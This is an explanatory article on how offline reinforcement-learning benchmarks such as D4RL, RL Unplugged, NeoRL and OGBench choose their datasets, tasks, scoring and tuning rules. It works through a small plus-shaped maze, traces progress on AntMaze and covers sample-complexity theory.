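# Benchmark design for offline reinforcement learning: dataset sizes, unsolved tasks and research progress

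## What an offline reinforcement-learning benchmark is made of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. It acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the program learns from a fixed dataset of past interactions, produced by other programs or people, with no new interaction during training. This is most attractive where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the example of medicine, where a partially trained program should not treat patients but treatment histories of real patients already exist.

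A benchmark is a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare algorithms. Publishing the tasks is enough for ordinary "online" reinforcement learning, but an offline benchmark must also include the data, and the choice of data strongly affects how hard the tasks are. D4RL, a suite of simulated control tasks from 2020, is still the field's default. OGBench followed in 2024 with longer and harder tasks.

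### States, actions and values in a small maze

One example is a maze shaped like a plus sign. Four corridors, each three cells long, meet at a junction B, so the maze has thirteen cells. The west corridor ends at A, the north at C, the south at D and the east at E. A robot starts at A and should reach C, six steps away.

The state is the robot's current cell, and the actions are the moves north, east, south and west. The reward is 1 for the step that enters C and 0 for every other step. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One recorded step (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition, and a sequence of transitions from start to finish is a trajectory.

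To prefer short routes, researchers multiply each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the discounted reward that a policy can expect from there on. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, the cell next to C has value 1, the junction has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and A has value 0.59. Many algorithms learn a slightly richer quantity, Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation:

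$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The equation relates each value to the value one step later, so an algorithm that applies it repeatedly spreads the reward at C backwards through the maze, one transition at a time. Once the values are right, the policy only has to pick the action with the highest Q.

### Learning from recordings alone

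Suppose a script walks the robot from A to D ten times and from D to C ten times, always by the shortest route. The script is the behavior policy, the policy that collected the dataset. Each walk takes six steps, so the dataset holds 120 transitions. No walk goes from A to C, and none enters the east corridor.

At junction B, the recordings contain moves south and north but none east. A neural network that estimates Q still outputs a value for going east, but the data doesn't constrain it. The true value of going east is 0.66, since the robot would have to turn round and come back, and going north is worth 0.81. If the network estimates 0.95 for east, a policy that picks the highest estimate walks into the dead end. Online, the robot would soon correct the error by trying the east corridor and finding nothing, but offline the error remains, and the maximum in the Bellman equation carries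 it back into the values of the cells that lead to B.

This mismatch between the actions in the dataset and those the learned policy would take is called distribution shift. Levine and colleagues treat it as the fundamental challenge of offline reinforcement learning. An algorithm can limit the shift by keeping the learned policy close to the behavior policy, but the learned policy has to depart from the recorded behavior somewhere to do better.

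### Stitching, goals and horizon

The obvious alternative is to imitate the recordings, which researchers call behavioral cloning. In the plus-shaped maze, the imitator reaches B but then has no basis for choosing a direction, because ten of the recorded walks go south from there and ten go north. Learning values works better because it propagates the reward at C back along the D-to-C walks to the junction, then along the first half of the A-to-D walks to A. This produces a route from A to C that no single trajectory contains. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls this stitching.

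In goal-conditioned RL, a single policy receives a goal along with the state and must work for all goals. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as reaching any state from any other in as few steps as possible. The dataset then needs no rewards, but it needs broad coverage, meaning that it contains the states a good policy would visit and the actions it would take. The little maze has 13 × 12 = 156 pairs of start and goal. The recorded walks directly demonstrate 42, and stitching adds nine, from the three cells of the west corridor to the three of the north corridor. The other 105 require at least one move that appears nowhere in the data, such as any step back out of the north corridor. Every recorded walk is the shortest route to its own endpoint, so better demonstrations of the same two walks would not help. For this reason, Park and colleagues distinguish "goal stitching"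 from the older kind of stitching, which matters only when the recorded behavior is poor.

The horizon is the number of steps between the start of a task and its goal. It is six in the maze, about 400 for the longest task in D4RL's AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and about 3,000 for the longest OGBench task with a simulated humanoid. Long horizons make learning harder because discounting shrinks distant rewards and mistakes accumulate. At γ = 0.99, a reward 400 steps away keeps only 1.8% of its value. Levine and colleagues illustrate the accumulation of mistakes with a learner that imitates perfect demonstrations and errs with probability ε per step on states like those in its training data. Trained on a fixed dataset, it makes up to C + H²ε mistakes over a horizon of H steps, where C is a constant. If it can also gather correctly labeled data in the states that its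 own policy visits, the bound falls to C + Hε. The squared term arises because one early mistake can take the learner into unfamiliar states, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. Ignoring C, an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps gives bounds of 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes respectively. Both bounds are negligible for the six-step maze, so success in a small maze is weak evidence of success in a large one.

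### What the designer has to fix

Turning the maze into a benchmark means settling six things.

| To fix | In the plus-shaped maze |
|---|---|
| Environment | Thirteen cells, four moves, a time limit |
| Behavior policy | A script that walks from A to D and from D to C |
| Number of transitions | 120 |
| Evaluation tasks | Start at A, reach C |
| Score | Percentage of attempts that reach C |
| Rules for tuning | Choose settings in a different maze, then test once in this one |

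An offline benchmark needs an environment for testing the trained policy, even though training never uses it. Recorded data alone is not enough, since the new policy takes actions whose consequences nobody recorded. Fu and colleagues judged statistical methods for estimating a policy's quality from logs too unreliable in 2020. They cited a 2017 competition on advertising data in which the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, despite a huge dataset. Most laboratories cannot test on real equipment, as Fu (2020) points out in *D4RL*, an article for general readers, using the example of self-driving cars. The D4RL and OGBench benchmarks both test in simulation for this reason.

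Simulators change, however. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) present a library for sharing such datasets. They warn that a different time limit or simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable, and an array of transitions alone doesn't record either. Their format therefore stores the environment's specification, the random seeds and the software versions with the data.

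The behavior policy determines which states and actions a dataset covers. D4RL includes data from hand-written planners, human demonstrators and partly trained agents, because real data come from many sources. Fu illustrates the danger of a narrow source with a hospital whose records contain medicine only for the very sick, few of whom survive, and no treatment for the mildly sick, nearly all of whom do. A naive algorithm could learn from these records that treatment kills. The number of transitions is a separate choice. D4RL datasets typically have a million, but they range from 3,680 for one set of kitchen demonstrations to four million for the largest of the simple mazes. OGBench's standard datasets have one to five million.

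The choice of evaluation tasks can change how algorithms rank. D4RL's AntMaze tests one fixed pair of start and goal, while OGBench uses five pairs per task. On D4RL's large maze, Park and colleagues measured success rates of 64% for GCIQL and 37% for QRL, both goal-conditioned methods. With five goals in the same maze layout, GCIQL scored 34% and QRL 75%. The training data also differed, so the number of goals may not explain the whole reversal.

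Tuning is the least visible of the six choices. Every algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that a person chooses before training, such as how tightly to hold the policy to the data. A researcher who trains twenty policies with different settings, runs all twenty in the maze and publishes the best has used information that the dataset does not contain. D4RL's designers tried to prevent this by naming some tasks for tuning and others for final evaluation. According to Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, many papers nevertheless pick their settings by running policies in the test environment, and seldom report how many runs they used. They separate four settings that tend to go under one name:

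- train one policy and deploy it unchanged;
- train several and choose among them with a limited number of trial runs before deployment;
- train several and choose after deployment, from how they perform;
- train one and continue training it on new data.

They also propose that a "method" should mean an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter that stays the same across datasets. Otherwise one name refers to a different method on each task. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) follows a less strict rule and uses one configuration for each family of tasks.

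A benchmark also includes a rule for which checkpoint of a policy to score. Younis and colleagues report the score of the best checkpoint from each training run, which they need test runs to identify. Park and colleagues average the last three evaluations, so they don't need test runs to choose a checkpoint.

### Two ways to score

Rewards differ in scale from task to task, so D4RL's designers rescaled them:

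$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

Scores are normalized so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. In D4RL's smallest maze for a rolling ball, the published results imply a raw score of about 23.9 for the random policy and 161.9 for the expert. One algorithm earned a raw reward of 110.4, so its normalized score was 100 × (110.4 − 23.9) / (161.9 − 23.9), or 62.7. Another earned 1.7, which gave it a normalized score of −16, worse than random.

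The score depends on which policy is used as the expert. For the ball mazes, the expert is the hand-written controller that collected the data. Younis and colleagues trained new experts for a set of simulated running tasks, and on one of them, HalfCheetah, the new expert's return is 1.34 times that of the D4RL expert. A policy that scored 100 on the old scale would score roughly 75 on the new one. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) defines the expert as whatever policy produced the dataset, so a score of 100 there means matching the average return of the recorded trajectories, however good or bad that was.

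The success rate is the percentage of test episodes in which the policy reaches the goal. OGBench calculates it for a trained policy from 750 attempts, with 50 attempts at each of five goals in each of three evaluation rounds. A success rate of 20% can mean that the policy reaches every goal one time in five, or that it always reaches one goal and never reaches the other four. In tasks such as AntMaze, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the normalized score and the success rate are the same.

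### What a score of zero leaves open

Suppose someone trains an algorithm on the maze recordings and starts the robot at A a few hundred times, but the robot never reaches C. The zero success rate could have four causes.

The dataset may be too small. If a four-legged robot replaces the simple one, 120 transitions pass through every corridor on the route but include far too few examples of how to move the legs. More recordings of the same kind would help.

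A dataset may have poor coverage. If the script had only walked between A and D, no transition would enter the north corridor, and adding a million more from the same script would not help. Park and colleagues tested a task in which a robot arm moves a single cube. When they removed the random noise from the expert actions that generated the data, success fell from 99% to 6%. They attribute the fall to lost coverage, because demonstrations without noise include few of the states that a slightly inaccurate policy reaches.

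A task may go unsolved because the algorithm is too weak, even when the data are adequate. On one of D4RL's medium-sized AntMaze tasks, eight offline algorithms scored 0, while conservative Q-learning (CQL), which keeps its value estimates low for actions outside the data, scored 61.2 from the same million transitions. Without CQL, every entry for that task in Fu and colleagues' comparison would have been zero, and a reader could reasonably have blamed the dataset.

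Finally, the task may be impossible. If the time limit is five steps, no policy can get from A to C. In one OGBench task, a robot arm presses buttons on a four-by-four grid, and each press also flips the neighboring buttons. Some patterns are unreachable from the starting one, so the designers had to make sure that every test goal was solvable. This cause overlaps with poor coverage, since the maze is unsolvable from a dataset with no recordings of the north corridor but easy from another dataset.

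More careful measurement does not distinguish between the four possible causes of failure. Zero successes in 750 independent attempts already put the true success rate below about half a percent, but the cause is still unknown. Yet the cause determines whether the remedy is to record more data, record data differently, invent a better algorithm, or repair the task. This is why Park and colleagues hold that a task gives no useful signal if it is too hard or "unsolvable from the given dataset", however interesting it looks.

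Online benchmarks suffer less from this ambiguity because the learner gathers its own data. If it has seen too few transitions, it can collect more, and if it has never entered the north corridor, its own exploration has failed. Two of the four causes become part of what the benchmark measures, so a zero means either a weak algorithm or an impossible task. Exploration sometimes fails completely. Soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, scored 0 on all six of D4RL's AntMaze tasks, while plain imitation of the recordings scored 65 on the easiest.

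An offline algorithm cannot explore, so whoever assembles the dataset must make sure it covers what the algorithm needs to learn. Designers would like a test that confirms a dataset is sufficient before anyone trains on it, but Levine and colleagues knew of none in 2020. They assumed adequate coverage for the rest of their tutorial and noted that even defining it formally was an open problem.

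## 2020 to 2023: D4RL, RL Unplugged and the hard maze tasks

There is no test of whether a dataset is sufficient, so researchers have to choose its size and contents by judgment. Until 2020, most research groups made these choices separately, usually by training an agent online in a familiar simulator and recording its behavior. They then checked whether a new algorithm could improve on that behavior. Fu and colleagues objected that real logs rarely come from a single trained agent, and that recent algorithms performed little differently from simple baselines on such datasets, as Wu, Tucker and Nachum had found in 2019.

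Comparing papers was just as hard. In *RL Unplugged*, Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues (2020) report trouble reimplementing one popular algorithm and scaling up two others. They left those two out of part of their comparison because they couldn't tell whether the algorithms or their code was at fault. One reviewer, whose report is on the paper's page at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, also complained that datasets were scarce while new algorithms claiming the best results kept arriving. Two shared suites then appeared, D4RL in April 2020 and RL Unplugged in June.

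### Building D4RL

Fu and colleagues chose tasks with properties that real recordings often have but earlier tests left out. Some recordings are narrow because a cautious or expert operator does the same thing every time. Others are undirected, showing agents pursuing aims unrelated to the task, so a learner has to stitch useful pieces together. Rewards may be sparse, and the recorded behavior may be mediocre.

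A planner that collects data by following waypoints through a maze keeps track of which ones it has passed, so its next move depends on more than the robot's current state. A learned policy that takes only the current state as input cannot reproduce that behavior exactly. The same problem arises when human demonstrators react to things the learner cannot observe. In both cases, algorithms that need to estimate the behavior policy's action probabilities start from a wrong estimate.

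The result was 42 datasets in seven domains, five of which came from earlier work by other researchers.

| Domain | What the agent does | Who produced the data | Transitions per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Rolls a ball to a goal | Waypoint planner | 1, 2 and 4 million |
| AntMaze | Walks a four-legged robot to a goal | The same planner, with a trained walking policy | 1 million each |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Makes simulated bodies run or hop | Untrained, partly trained and expert agents | 100,930 to 2 million |
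| Adroit | Uses a robot hand on a pen, door, hammer or ball | People, and policies trained from their demonstrations | 5,000 to 1 million |
| FrankaKitchen | Operates a kitchen with a robot arm | People | 3,680 and 136,950 |
| Flow | Controls cars to smooth traffic | A model of human driving, and random actions | 1 million |
| CARLA | Drives from camera images | Hand-written controllers | 100,000 and 2 million |

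The names of the datasets for the running tasks recur throughout the literature and describe how good the recorded agent was. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained soft actor-critic online, stopped it early and collected a million transitions from the resulting policy. "Random" comes from an untrained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced on its way to the medium level, including its early failures. "Medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of medium and expert data to test whether an algorithm can pick out the better half.

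Adroit has two further types of dataset. The "human" datasets hold 25 demonstrations each. For the "cloned" datasets, the designers trained a policy to imitate those demonstrations, ran it, and mixed the resulting data with the originals, as a practitioner short of data might do.

Researchers still use D4RL regularly. Younis and colleagues host a D4RL collection of 31 datasets with the scripts that generate them. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the suite to test control programs that coding agents write.

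### Were the sizes justified?

Fu and colleagues never explain why D4RL's datasets usually contain a million transitions, but a few of the odder sizes have practical origins. The size of each medium-replay set depended on how long training took, which was 200,920 transitions for the one-legged Hopper and about 101,000 for each of the other two bodies. The size of the human sets depended on how much demonstration data there was. The full dataset for driving through a CARLA town takes more than 30 gigabytes, so the designers also made a subsample of 100,000 transitions and used it for their experiments.

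The dataset sizes for the 2-D mazes look more deliberate. They grow with the maze, from one million transitions for the smallest to two million for the medium and four million for the large. Fu and colleagues do not explain the doubling, and they did not repeat it in AntMaze, which replaces the ball with an ant that must learn to coordinate eight joints. All six AntMaze datasets have one million transitions, so in the largest maze the ant gets a quarter as much data as the ball.

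An appendix to the D4RL paper states that hard tasks give a benchmark room for improvement, but that designers should also offer some confidence that a solution exists. It gives two reasons to think AntMaze is solvable. First, plots of the trajectories showed that the ant had walked every corridor several times. Second, the ant followed the same planner as the ball in Maze2D, which most methods could solve, and its gait is a fairly regular cycle, so AntMaze should be solvable too.

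The plots are reasonable evidence that the data reach the right places, but they cannot show whether a million transitions are enough to learn to walk there. The analogy with the ball is weaker, because the paper reports low scores on the ball tasks. The best offline method scored 33.8 on the medium Maze2D task and 40.6 on the large one, on a scale where 100 is the level of the planner that made the data. Elsewhere in the paper, Fu and colleagues call the large maze a surprising challenge for most methods. So when they published the AntMaze tasks, their belief that the data sufficed rested on the plots and on a comparison with a largely unsolved task.

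### RL Unplugged

RL Unplugged, from DeepMind and Google Brain, draws on four collections of simulated tasks: Atari video games, DeepMind's control suite, courses in which a humanoid or virtual rodent sees through its own camera, and tasks with added nuisances such as action delays. Agents trained online produced all of the data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this a fundamental issue with the benchmark, a criticism Fu and colleagues had already made. D4RL has a wider range of data sources, while RL Unplugged has more tasks that require memory or learning from images.

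RL Unplugged's dataset sizes vary far more than D4RL's. For the control tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues recorded entire training runs and then thinned them, reasoning that offline methods tend to need much less data. They also discarded two-thirds of the successful episodes to limit the number of good examples. This left 40 episodes for swinging up a pole on a cart and 3,000 for making a humanoid run, or 40,000 and three million transitions at 1,000 steps per episode. More complex bodies generally got more data, but the paper gives no rule for setting the sizes. Each Atari game comes with five runs of 50 million transitions, in total 250 times the size of the typical D4RL dataset.

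For four tasks, the designers released small, medium and large datasets, which for the walking humanoid meant 4,000, 8,000 and 20,000 episodes. When they combined the nuisances in one task, they kept only the large version "to ensure the task is still solvable". This links dataset size to solvability, but they report no measurement to support the link.

RL Unplugged handled hard tasks differently from D4RL. It left out nine Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, because they are very hard to explore, and four more because the agent that would have collected the data played them badly. If the collecting agent never finds the reward, its recordings cannot show a learner how to reach it. D4RL could include its large mazes because a planner that already knew the layout steered the ant through them. Two control tasks in RL Unplugged, inserting a ball and inserting a peg with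 a robot arm, had no published solution. The designers trained the collecting agents until they considered these tasks solved, which provided evidence that a solution existed.

RL Unplugged's clearest advance was its rule for tuning. Gulcehre and colleagues distinguish "online policy selection", the common practice of tuning in the test simulator, from "offline policy selection", which doesn't allow use of the simulator until the final test. Online selection measures what an algorithm could achieve with perfect tuning, but it favors methods with many settings to try. For offline selection, they used a deliberately simple procedure. They reserved some tasks in each collection for tuning, including nine of the 46 Atari games, found the settings with the best overall score on those tasks, and applied them unchanged to the rest.

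The procedure could expose fragile methods. DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari, did noticeably worse on the 37 games where nobody had tuned it. D4RL's designers had also set tasks aside for tuning, but *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* says D4RL imposes no particular protocol, which suggests that their recommendation had little influence two years later.

### The case for smaller and more cautious data

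One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought RL Unplugged was not ready for publication because nothing in it came close to a complex industrial application. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) built a third benchmark, *NeoRL*, in response to a similar objection. They argue that a "reality gap" separates the existing suites from practice. People who run factories or power systems repeat what they know works instead of letting a controller explore at random, so their logs record cautious, repetitive behavior. The logs are also often small, except in businesses such as online recommendation. These operators also cannot test twenty candidate policies on the live plant.

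For each NeoRL environment, Qin and colleagues trained an agent to convergence and saved earlier versions of it that earned about 25%, 50% and 75% of the final return. They used these versions to collect the data, adding noise to a fifth of the actions in most environments. Most tasks have datasets of 99, 999 and 9,999 trajectories. The environments include a simulated industrial plant, stock trading, electricity storage in buildings and three of the usual running tasks.

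Their most useful idea was to compare a learned policy with the controller that produced the data, run without noise. Researchers normally compare the policy with the average return in the dataset, but noise lowers that average, and a company that already had the controller could switch the noise off. On one Hopper task, the saved controller earns 2,294 without noise and 1,551 with it. An offline algorithm called BCQ, trained on the largest version of that dataset, earned 1,885, so it beat the recorded data but would have been a worse choice than the old controller with the noise off.

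By this standard, most methods performed poorly. Across 51 tasks, six offline algorithms failed to beat plain imitation in 153 of 306 comparisons, and only CQL was significantly better than imitation. More data did not reliably help. On the medium-quality Hopper data, CQL's return rose from 2,155 to 2,766 to 3,004 as the dataset grew a hundredfold, but on the equivalent HalfCheetah data it rose from 6,106 to 6,580 and then fell to 6,455. Qin and colleagues suspect that the algorithms' sensitivity to their settings is partly responsible.

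They also tested whether one could choose among trained policies using only recorded data, with a method that learns a value function for each candidate. On nine tasks, the resulting ranking had essentially no correlation with the true ranking (−0.005 on average). On a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, the policy it ranked first scored 0.09 on average, while a random pick would have scored 0.43. This result helps explain why so few researchers adopted strict offline tuning.

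NeoRL has had a modest following, mostly for the part that resembles D4RL. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses only NeoRL's three running tasks, at the middle dataset size. That is about a million transitions, as in D4RL, if a trajectory lasts the usual 1,000 steps. NeoRL's successor, NeoRL-2 (2025), has long time delays and tasks modeled on nuclear fusion and healthcare. According to *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), the strongest existing method on NeoRL-2 was TD3+BC, a very simple algorithm from 2021.

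Other researchers wanted more data. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes D4RL and RL Unplugged as relatively small and synthetic, and replaces them with more than a million games of StarCraft II, mostly played by amateurs. Both complaints can be right, because a factory's logs and a game company's logs differ in size by orders of magnitude, so no single number of transitions is realistic for every application.

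### AntMaze from 2020 to 2026

AntMaze was the first prominent set of offline tasks that almost no method could solve when it was published. Several offline methods in the original comparison managed the smallest, U-shaped maze. On the four larger tasks, 29 of the offline methods' 32 scores were exactly zero, and the best was 8.

CQL changed this within two months. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the ordinary Bellman error:

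$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q-\hat{\mathcal{B}}Q)^2\big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the dataset, π̂β is the behavior policy, B̂Q is the Bellman target computed from the recorded transitions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm term lowers the values of all actions, especially those with the highest values. The next term raises the values of actions that appear in the data.

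Suppose that at junction B of the plus-shaped maze, the network estimates 0.95 for east, 0.81 for north and 0.66 for both south and west. The first term pushes these down with weights of 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.22. The recordings go north half the time and south half the time, so the second term pushes each of those up with weight 0.5. Together, the two terms lower east and west and raise north and south. The Bellman error keeps north and south close to what the data support, but no recording goes east, so that estimate keeps falling until the policy prefers north. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value, and that the α required shrinks as the data grow.

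*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, October 2021) avoids evaluating unseen actions by estimating a state's value only from the actions recorded there. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses an asymmetric squared error that weights underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1 − τ, so a high τ moves the estimate from the average towards the best recorded action. At the junction, north is worth 0.81 and south 0.66. With τ = 0.5 the state's value is the average, 0.73, and with τ = 0.9 it is 0.79, and neither requires an estimate for east. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Kostrikov and colleagues found a high τ crucial on the mazes that need stitching, which makes sense because an average would lose some value at every junction on the way back to the start.

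Later methods changed how closely the policy follows the data and how it represents that data. The figures from IQL onward come from *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026), which compares nine methods.

| Method | Year | Main idea | AntMaze average (six tasks) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | at release, 2020 | Imitate the recordings | 20.0 | Fu and colleagues |
| BCQ | at release, 2020 | Choose only among actions that a model of the data generates | 23.8 | Fu and colleagues |
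| CQL | 2020 | Push down the values of unrecorded actions | 50.6 | Fu and colleagues |
| IQL | 2021 | Learn values from recorded actions only | 57.2 | Tarasov and Katzschmann |
| ReBRAC | 2023 | Penalize distance from recorded actions, with careful engineering | 78.7 | Tarasov and Katzschmann |
| FQL | 2025 | Model the data with a generative "flow" that can represent several distinct actions in one state | 83.5 | Tarasov and Katzschmann |
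| FAC | 2026 | Use such a flow to find unlikely actions and lower their values | 85.3 | Tarasov and Katzschmann |
| ReBRAC-v2 | 2026 | Train one flow directly as the policy | 90.2 | Tarasov and Katzschmann |

Comparisons between the two sources are approximate. Tarasov and Katzschmann report 17.2 for behavioral cloning, about three points below the release figure. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives more reason for caution. It reproduces an earlier comparison in which CQL averages 11.4 on AntMaze and imitation averages 16.7, so a reader who saw only that table would conclude that CQL was no improvement over imitation.

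Small implementation choices account for some of these differences. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023) lists several that IQL or CQL used on AntMaze and most other methods did not. One was to subtract 1 from every reward, so that the ant receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. As long as an episode ends at the goal, this leaves the best route the same, but with γ = 0.99 it multiplies the difference in value between any two states by 100, which makes the difference easier for a network to learn.

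The two big jumps in the table came from different sources. CQL more than doubled the best average with a new idea. ReBRAC gained more than 20 points over IQL through better engineering, while keeping the principle of TD3+BC, which adds a penalty for straying from the recorded actions to an ordinary value-learning algorithm. Re-tuned versions of old baselines have also improved results elsewhere.

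The mazes also separated value learning from methods that treat offline RL as prediction, which several groups proposed around 2021. These methods train a model on the recordings, give it a high target return, and execute the actions it predicts. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports an AntMaze average of 19.8 for Decision Transformer, the best-known method of this type, barely above imitation. The paper's own refinement, which also gives more weight to successful recordings, reaches 29.5. Such methods do not pass value backwards from one trajectory to another, which is how a robot starting at A learns from the D-to-C walks in the little maze.

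By the summer of 2020, the two medium tasks were no longer unsolved, as CQL had scored above 50 on both. It scored only 15.8 and 14.9 on the two large ones. The gap has since narrowed, but not every method has closed it. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports 97.4 on the U-shaped maze and 65.4 on one of the large mazes, even though its method also makes 90,000 queries about which behavior is preferable.

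These scores show that a million transitions were enough to solve the ant tasks, even in the large maze, and that the early zeros came from the algorithms. Fu and colleagues could only argue this in 2020, when their choice of dataset size was still a guess. Later methods confirmed it by solving the tasks.

On the eight human and cloned datasets for Adroit's hand tasks, the best average score Tarasov and Katzschmann report is 33.6, and every method they compare fails to learn to open a door from 25 human demonstrations. We can't determine from the scores alone whether those 25 demonstrations, 6,729 transitions in all, are too few.

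### The crowded running tasks

The Gym-MuJoCo running tasks are D4RL's most familiar domain. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) compares methods on nine of these datasets. One of its baselines imitates only the 10% of trajectories with the highest return, with no value learning.

| Method | HalfCheetah, medium | Walker2d, medium-expert | Average of nine datasets |
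|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate everything | 42.6 | 86.0 | 51.2 |
| Imitate the best 10% | 41.8 | 108.5 | 69.8 |
| IQL | 47.5 | 109.2 | 77.4 |
| CQL, improved version | 48.2 | 109.6 | 81.3 |

On the medium-expert data for Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the methods in the last three rows score within about a point of each other, all above the expert's 100. On the medium HalfCheetah data, all four methods score between 41.8 and 48.2. The mixed datasets were hard in 2020, when most algorithms did no better with expert data added than without it. By 2023, a filtering method and an imitation method did well on them. These tasks reward every step of forward motion, so a trajectory's total return shows whether it is worth copying. In the larger mazes, there may be few complete examples to copy.

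With margins this thin, mixing up dataset versions can change a ranking. D4RL's maintainers reissued the running datasets, and researchers mark the versions "-v0" and "-v2". Kostrikov and colleagues found that earlier work had mistakenly reported CQL's results from the old version. Plain imitation scored 29.0 on the medium Hopper data in the original D4RL comparison and 56.8 on the "-v2" data in the 2023 comparison. That increase is larger than the average gap between IQL and imitation across the nine datasets.

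Kostrikov and colleagues also judged Adroit and FrankaKitchen less useful for telling algorithms apart, since most methods did about as well as imitation on them. Comparisons therefore depended heavily on AntMaze, whose six tasks cover only three maze layouts.

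## 2020 to 2024: how much data offline learning needs

The D4RL paper could only argue that its datasets were large enough. Meanwhile, theorists tried to calculate how many transitions an offline algorithm needs. For small problems, they found a formula that is close to the best possible. For problems as large as controlling a robot, they showed that similar guarantees fail without strong extra assumptions, so the practical evidence comes from experiments that vary the data.

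### How well the data cover a good policy

Any such formula needs a number for coverage. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built theirs on the concentrability coefficient of a single policy:

$$C^\star = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\star(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}$$

Here d\*(s, a) is the share of time the best policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps weighted less by the discount factor, and dᵇ(s, a) is the share of the dataset with that state and action. The coefficient is the largest value of d\*(s, a) / dᵇ(s, a) over all states and actions. It equals 1 when the data match the best policy's behavior exactly, and it is infinite when the data omit an action that the best policy takes.

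If entering C returns the robot to A in the plus-shaped maze, the best policy repeats the six-step route. With γ = 0.9, the first move takes up 21.3% of the discounted time, and the share falls with each move to 12.6% for the last. The 120 recorded transitions contain twelve different moves, ten times each, so each move makes up 8.3% of the data. The worst ratio between the two shares is 21.3 / 8.3, or 2.56, for the first move. Other recordings of the same maze give very different ratios.

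| Data | Share of the move north at B | C\* for the route from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Only walks from A to C | 16.7% | 1.3 |
| Half the walks from A to D, half from D to C | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| Every move in every cell, equally often | 2.1% | 10.2 |
| 19 walks from A to D for each one from D to C | 0.8% | 18.7 |
| Only walks from A to D | 0% | infinite |

The evenly spread data look poor for this route, but they alone have a finite coefficient for reaching E, as goal-conditioned RL would require.

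Many earlier guarantees required a bounded ratio for every possible policy, so the data had to cover bad behavior as well as good. Rashidinejad and colleagues required it only for the best policy, so a single theory could cover both expert demonstrations and exploratory data. They also found that the gap between the learned policy and the best one ordinarily shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions, but in proportion to 1/N when the data are almost purely expert. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times the data in the first case and ten times the data in the second.

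### A sample-size formula for small problems

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, up to a constant and a logarithm, this many transitions are enough:

$$N \approx \frac{S\,C^\star}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

S is the number of states, and ε is how far the learned policy's value may fall below the best possible value. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and independently drawn transitions. It covers tabular problems, where the algorithm can keep a separate entry for every state and action.

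Doubling the number of states or the coefficient doubles the data required, halving the shortfall quadruples it, and doubling the effective horizon multiplies it by eight. Rashidinejad and colleagues' earlier bound grows with the fifth power of the effective horizon, while Li and colleagues' grows with the third, so at γ = 0.99 the earlier bound requires 10,000 times as much data. Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better on every problem with the same S, C\* and γ.

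Their algorithm counts how often each action appears in each state and uses the recordings to estimate where the action leads. It then applies the Bellman equation, subtracting a penalty from every value. The penalty shrinks as the count grows. This is the same pessimism as CQL's, in a form that theorists can analyze. The dataset has no recordings of the move east at junction B, so that move gets the largest penalty and a value of zero.

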